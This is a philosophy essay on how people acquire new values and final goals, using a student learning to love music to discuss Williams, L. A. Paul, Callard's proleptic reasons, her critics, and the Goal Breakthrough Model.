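Bernard Williams (1979) argued in *Internal and External Reasons* that a person can't have a reason to do something that serves none of their motives. He counted loyalties, projects, ways of evaluating things and patterns of emotional reaction as motives, as well as desires. On his view, a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead from their existing motives to wanting to do it. Deliberation based on a false belief isn't sound, so a man who wants a gin and tonic has no reason to drink petrol that he mistakes for gin.

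Deliberation includes more than finding means to an end. Irene might work out how to fit the listening around her other plans, or decide which of two conflicting plans matters more to her. Imagination can also change a person's motives. Someone who pictures an outcome in more concrete detail may lose the desire for it, and Williams adds that imagination "can create new possibilities and new desires". Suppose Irene pictures herself following four instruments in a quartet as easily as she follows four friends talking, and finds that she wants to be able to do it. She now has a new motive, and Williams can count it as a result of deliberation.

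A Humean can accept much of this concession. Irene only needs something in her that responds when she imagines music, perhaps a taste for patterns or for company. She needn't have wanted music all along. But on Sinhababu's stricter thesis, reasoning can produce a new desire only from an old one. A Humean who accepts this must say either that Irene's imagination gave an old desire a new object, or that it caused a new desire without reasoning, as the smell of bread can.

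Williams doesn't separate these possibilities. He sees "no fixed boundaries on the continuum from rational thought to inspiration and conversion". *The indeterminacy of desire and practical reason* traces part of this vagueness to his view that imagination, not rules, guides deliberation. Williams considered the vagueness a merit, but if almost any route to loving music can pass for deliberation, the claim that deliberation starts from existing motives excludes very little.

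Williams's account does exclude some reasons. In a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family insists that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but Owen hates everything about military life. Moving speeches might make him want to enlist, but he wouldn't have reasoned his way there. To show that he had a reason from the start, his family would have to show that correct deliberation would make him want to enlist whatever his motives were. Williams couldn't see what that deliberation would start from, and thought that calling Owen irrational was "bluff". He would presumably say the same to anyone who told Irene that she had a reason to love Brahms, if nothing in her could lead her there.

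Williams also mentions people who don't know of a reason to act themselves, but act because someone they trust believes there is one. This describes Irene's first weeks well. Her teacher says that a slow movement is worth hearing a fifth time, so she plays it again. She already trusts her teacher, and that trust can motivate her before she hears anything she values in the music.

### Making a vague goal specific

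Irene may have had the relevant goal all along in a vaguer form. In Williams's example, someone wants entertainment and decides what would make the evening entertaining. If they choose a concert, the concert is itself the evening's entertainment, as the film was in Pigden's example. Aurel Kolnai and David Wiggins, both of whom Williams cites, and later Henry Richardson used this idea to explain how people can reason about final goals as well as means.

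Suppose Irene wants a good life. That goal is too vague to tell her what to do on Tuesday, so she might reason like this:

1. She thinks of more definite versions, such as a life in music, a life in medicine or a life by the sea with a large family.
2. She compares each with her other commitments and with what she knows about herself. A life in music would leave time for her friends but might not pay enough to support her parents.
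3. She adopts the version that fits best, and adjusts either it or her other commitments where they clash.

A life in music is then a final goal for Irene, since it is what a good life consists of for her. Reasoning has helped her form that goal as well as work out how to reach it. This is probably the best case for saying that intelligence helps to make final goals. A Humean can accept it, because Irene starts from a desire for a good life. A rationalist can accept it too, and add that some versions of a good life really are better than others.

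But a wish for a good life fits nearly any way of living, so it can't explain why Irene chose music. Her other commitments might rule out every alternative, but usually several remain, and something else has to determine her choice. She also can't judge well how good a life in music would be, because she doesn't yet hear what is good about music. Callard was in this position when she began a doctorate in classics in her early twenties. She thinks that if anyone had asked what she hoped for, she would have said something vague about "a fulfilling life", but any fulfilment she could foresee was very different from what she had experienced.

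Callard therefore distinguishes students like Irene from people who are filling in a vague goal. In *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a critique of Callard's book, Wolfson (2024) says Callard holds that people in Irene's position, unlike people filling in a goal, depend on others to tell them how they are doing. Wolfson doubts that this separates the two groups, because a social climber who is learning to talk about wine knows exactly what he is after and still needs other people to correct him.

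### Judging a life by tastes one doesn't have

L. A. Paul generalizes Irene's difficulty. A transformative experience, in her sense, teaches people what they couldn't have known without it and changes what they care about. In Paul's *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019), Dracula offers the reader a single chance to become a vampire. The reader has talked to his minions, who describe their lives enthusiastically and think the choice is easy. Their advice is hard to use because they are judging by a vampire's tastes.

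Paul's main example is having a first child. In outline, the argument of Paul, in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, runs as follows:

1. People naturally decide whether to have a child by thinking about what it would be like for them.
2. Nobody can know what it is like to have their own child before they have one.
3. People who don't know what it would be like can't determine how good or bad it would be for them.

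Conclusion: choosing in this way is not rational, whether one chooses to have a child or to remain childless.

*How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting*, a reply to Paul, quotes her as calling the usual story about family planning "little more than pleasant fiction". She is criticizing a way of choosing rather than the choice itself. In *Transformative Choice*, Paul (2015) limits her conclusion to decisions based on what a person thinks parenthood would be like.

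The change in what people care about creates a further problem, which would remain even if they could predict the experience perfectly. Suppose Irene somehow knew how much she would value two ways of spending her Fridays, on a scale from 0 to 10:

| | By her present tastes | By the tastes she would acquire |
|---|---|---|
| A concert | 2 | 9 |
| A pub quiz | 7 | 5 |

Her present tastes favour the quiz and her later tastes would favour the concert. Adding the columns would give the concert 11 and the quiz 12, but this assumes that both sets of tastes should count equally, which is what is in dispute. Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who wrote about choices such as marrying or emigrating, thought that preferring either standard was arbitrary. As Callard explains, Ullmann-Margalit doubted that there was a rational way to make these choices, but didn't conclude that people who make them are irrational.

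Other philosophers think Paul's third premise is too strong. *Expecting the Unexpected* argues that people can estimate the value of experiences that are entirely new to them, so choosing whether to have one raises no special difficulty. A prospective parent could, for instance, ask how people with similar temperaments have found parenthood. *My thoughts on L. A. Paul's "Transformative Experience"* (2025) also argues that people can decide rationally whether to try for a child. These replies make the numbers in the table easier to estimate, but they don't settle which column Irene should use.

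Irene's choice is easier than the choice to become a parent. She can listen to one piece tonight, and she can leave the course if it bores her. Wolfson points out that dropping a music class may look bad on a transcript, whereas someone who dislikes parenthood is still a parent. Irene also doesn't have to commit all at once, because she can decide each week whether to continue.

Paul suggests that one way to choose rationally is to ask whether one wants new preferences at all. Someone who does can have the child to find out what she will come to care about. Callard objects that this reason is "promiscuous", since it supports emigrating just as well as having a child. It would also give Irene as much reason to take up beekeeping as music, so it can't explain why she chose music.

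### A reason that points ahead

Callard starts by contrasting Irene's kind of change with a more ordinary kind, which she calls self-cultivation. Callard used to be a vegetarian. When she visited relatives in Hungary, where the cooking invariably included meat, she decided that refusing it made her a bad guest, so she started eating meat and even tried to enjoy it. She already valued hospitality, so she knew what she would gain. In what Callard calls aspiration, a person tries to acquire a value that none of her existing values calls for. Irene doesn't expect music to relax her or impress anyone, and it takes time away from things she already likes.

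Irene's reason for listening is hard to state. Saying that music is valuable would claim more appreciation than she has, while saying that she wants a good grade would make her sound like a classmate who would be happy to get the grade without liking a single piece. Callard answers that Irene has one reason with two sides. One side is what appeals to her now, such as the grade, the chocolate, her teacher's approval or a daydream about making an entrance at a concert hall. The other is the value of music as she will see it if she succeeds. Callard calls this two-sided reason proleptic, meaning that it anticipates something not yet present. In an interview excerpted in Leiter Reports' *Economist Tyler Cowen (George Mason) talks to philosopher Agnes Callard (Chicago)* (2018), she says she wants to explain how people get themselves to care about things they don't yet care about.

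If their teacher promised Irene and her classmate an A whatever they did, her classmate would stop listening and Irene wouldn't. Katsafanas (2019) reports in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration* that Callard's good student would reject any inducement that didn't also help her come to appreciate music. Irene would stop buying the chocolate if she noticed that she was thinking about it throughout the symphony.

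Callard (2016), in *Proleptic Reasons*, argues that these reasons are not internal in Williams's sense, because learning to value something new doesn't satisfy the values one already has. She offers university students as evidence that people do this. Students go to university partly to find out what is worth wanting, so they are unlike ideal customers, who know what they want before they enter the shop. They are also unlike small children, whose parents and teachers decide what they should come to value. Callard concludes that students must be working towards values they only partly see. This convincingly describes at least some students, but it doesn't establish that they need a special kind of reason.

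### Whether ordinary desires are enough

Katsafanas accepts that people try to acquire new values, but he doesn't think this requires a new kind of reason. He used to detest running and wanted to stop at every moment of a run. But he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and meeting a challenge, so he kept at it. Running became easier, and he began to notice pleasures he had missed, such as his control over his fatigue. Eventually he loved running itself. He thinks he had ordinary reasons to run at every stage, and that only the mix of those reasons changed.

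Katsafanas also denies that a two-sided reason is unusual. A good athlete wants to win, but against an opponent who might beat him. He could win easily by playing against children, or make the game harder by tying his shoes together, but neither would satisfy him. His two wishes combine into a wish for a hard but winnable match, which we can understand without a new theory of reasons. Irene's inability to say exactly what she is after is not unusual either, since people often act on goals they only partly understand.

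A still simpler explanation is that Irene wants to want to listen to music. This is a second-order desire, meaning a desire about her own desires. She already has it, and taking the course is an ordinary way to satisfy it. The desire is also specific to music, rather than a desire for new tastes in general.

Callard partly answers this by arguing that a weak desire for music can explain only attempts to satisfy it, such as putting on a favourite song, and not attempts to strengthen it. But a desire to want music does explain attempts to strengthen the desire for music. Wolfson quotes her other answer, that such second-order desires rest on the value of music itself, which the student so far appreciates only weakly. The dispute is then about what made Irene want to love music.

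Wolfson describes two students who might fit the story. One is already interested, perhaps because a performance once moved her, or because she saw friends absorbed in a piece and suspected they were hearing something she wasn't. Wolfson himself was at once baffled, put off and intrigued when he first heard modern free improvisation. Such a student can say she wants to find out what there is to hear, which is a good reason and one she has now. The other student gets almost nothing from music but believes she ought to, and feels guilty. She is really interested in improving herself, and would have chosen stamp collecting if she had thought as highly of it.

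Wolfson thinks Callard's descriptions mostly fit the guilty student, although her theory is meant to describe someone with a partial grasp of music's value. In his view, she leaves out pleasure and what Plato called eros, the pull of something a person has encountered but doesn't yet possess. People can't simply decide to feel that pull. Callard admits that aspiration begins before the aspirant has control over it, but she says little about how it begins.

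The critics' view is a more convincing explanation of what moves Irene. Interest, guilt, admiration, trust and chocolate are all available to her today, and all can get her to the library. She doesn't love music yet, so that love can't get her there, although her expectation of it can. Callard's account better explains why Irene will one day find her early reasons inadequate without thinking she was foolish to act on them.

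Still, the second-order desire only moves the problem back a step, because Irene once didn't want to love music. A Humean can easily name the older motives of Wolfson's two students, such as curiosity or a wish to be cultivated. A rationalist needs a stranger case, in which someone concludes from an argument that music is worth loving and sets out to love it, though they have never enjoyed it, admire nobody who does and feel no guilt. Callard's own examples don't go that far. Katsafanas observes that all her aspirants have models to follow, and that she never seems to consider anyone who aspires to value something nobody else values. With such a person, we could at least rule out admiration and trust as motives.

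### The Goal Breakthrough Model

The philosophers' accounts mostly begin after Irene has thought of learning to love music. Sheldon, Lee and Reeve (2024), in *How people find better lifegoals*, try to explain how people come up with such goals. Their Goal Breakthrough Model adapts the stages of creative thinking that Graham Wallas described in 1926. Their main example is a stockbroker who is getting richer but remains unhappy, and who gets some satisfaction from volunteering:

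1. **Dissatisfaction:** he notices that something is wrong with his life.
2. **Preparation:** he asks himself what he really wants and finds no answer.
3. **Incubation:** he turns to other things, and his mind continues to work on the question without his awareness.
4. **Illumination:** it suddenly occurs to him that he could manage the finances of a charitable foundation.
5. **Elaboration:** he commits himself to the idea, which is the change that the Rubicon model describes, and works out how to do it.

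Feelings matter at several points in this process. Dissatisfaction alerts people to a problem, and an idea reaches awareness when the feeling that it is right is strong enough. Sheldon and colleagues think people have a partly unconscious valuing process that favours options that would be good for them. If an idea turns out to feel wrong, the search begins again. In a smaller example, someone starts writing a card to a sick friend, feels that a card isn't enough and later thinks of baking a cake.

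The direct evidence for the model comes from two studies, published in 2023, in which people rated their own thoughts. In one, participants recalled working out what they really wanted to do in life. In the other, they were told at the start that they would identify a goal breakthrough by the end, and they reported their thoughts before and after a period of distraction. In both studies, people who reported more deliberate preparation also reported more nonconscious thought afterwards, and people who reported more nonconscious thought had a stronger "aha" experience. A stronger "aha" experience was associated with larger gains in well-being and in the satisfaction of psychological needs.

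This is weak support because people can't observe thinking that happens outside their awareness, and Sheldon and colleagues acknowledge that asking them about it is a problem. A general tendency to give high ratings would produce the same chain of results, whether or not one stage led to the next. In the second study, people were also told that they would have a breakthrough within minutes, so some may have come up with a goal because they were expected to, and described it to fit that expectation. Sheldon and colleagues don't mention checking whether people later pursued their new goals.

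The model also assigns the stages to three networks of brain regions. The default mode network, which is active when people's minds wander or when they think about their own past and future, supplies ideas. The salience network picks out the ideas that matter to the person, and the cognitive control network directs the search and carries out the plan. Sheldon and colleagues base these assignments on studies of creative problem-solving, and say that no neuroscience research has tested the model directly.

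Even if the model is right, it fits the stockbroker better than Irene. He already enjoyed helping his community, so his new career serves a value he had before. In Callard's terms this is self-cultivation, though it could also be a vague wish for satisfying work becoming more specific. Irene has no comparable history of enjoying symphonies. The model might explain why she thought of a music course during a dull winter, but it doesn't explain how she could come to love what she hears there.

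### Where emotion and imagination come in

Making a vague goal specific requires the least emotion. Irene has to imagine some possible lives, and she could compare them calmly, but to settle on one she has to value it more than the others. Elliot could probably have listed as many possible lives as she does, and then spent hours deciding how to sort them instead of choosing one.

Williams's account requires imagination whenever a new desire doesn't follow from an old one by ordinary planning. It doesn't always require emotion, since the motives he has in mind include projects and loyalties that a person may hardly feel. The Goal Breakthrough Model requires both, because a person starts searching for a new goal only when they feel dissatisfied and can find one only by using imagination.

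In Callard's account, emotion is needed mainly at the end of the process. On her definition of valuing, Irene hasn't come to value music until it affects her emotionally, however much she knows about it. Wolfson's account needs emotion at the start, because his interested student has already felt some pleasure or fascination, and his guilty student also begins with an emotion, though it is about herself.

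Paul's argument suggests a limit on imagination in all of these accounts. Episodic future thinking made people more patient about money, but they already knew what money was worth. Irene can picture the hall, the programme and the friends beside her, but she has never loved a symphony, so she can't imagine the part of the evening that would make it worthwhile. Imagination can make her curious enough to enrol, but it probably can't make her love music in advance.

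That love may come mostly from listening, as Katsafanas's love of running came from running. Wolfson quotes the scholar Myles Burnyeat, who found a similar idea in Aristotle. On this view, a person learns in the full sense that skiing is enjoyable only by trying it and coming to enjoy it. Intelligence can still help. Once Irene has learned to recognise a theme, she can be surprised when the cellos bring it back in a minor key. But she could also learn to follow every theme, write an excellent essay about them and still not enjoy the symphony.
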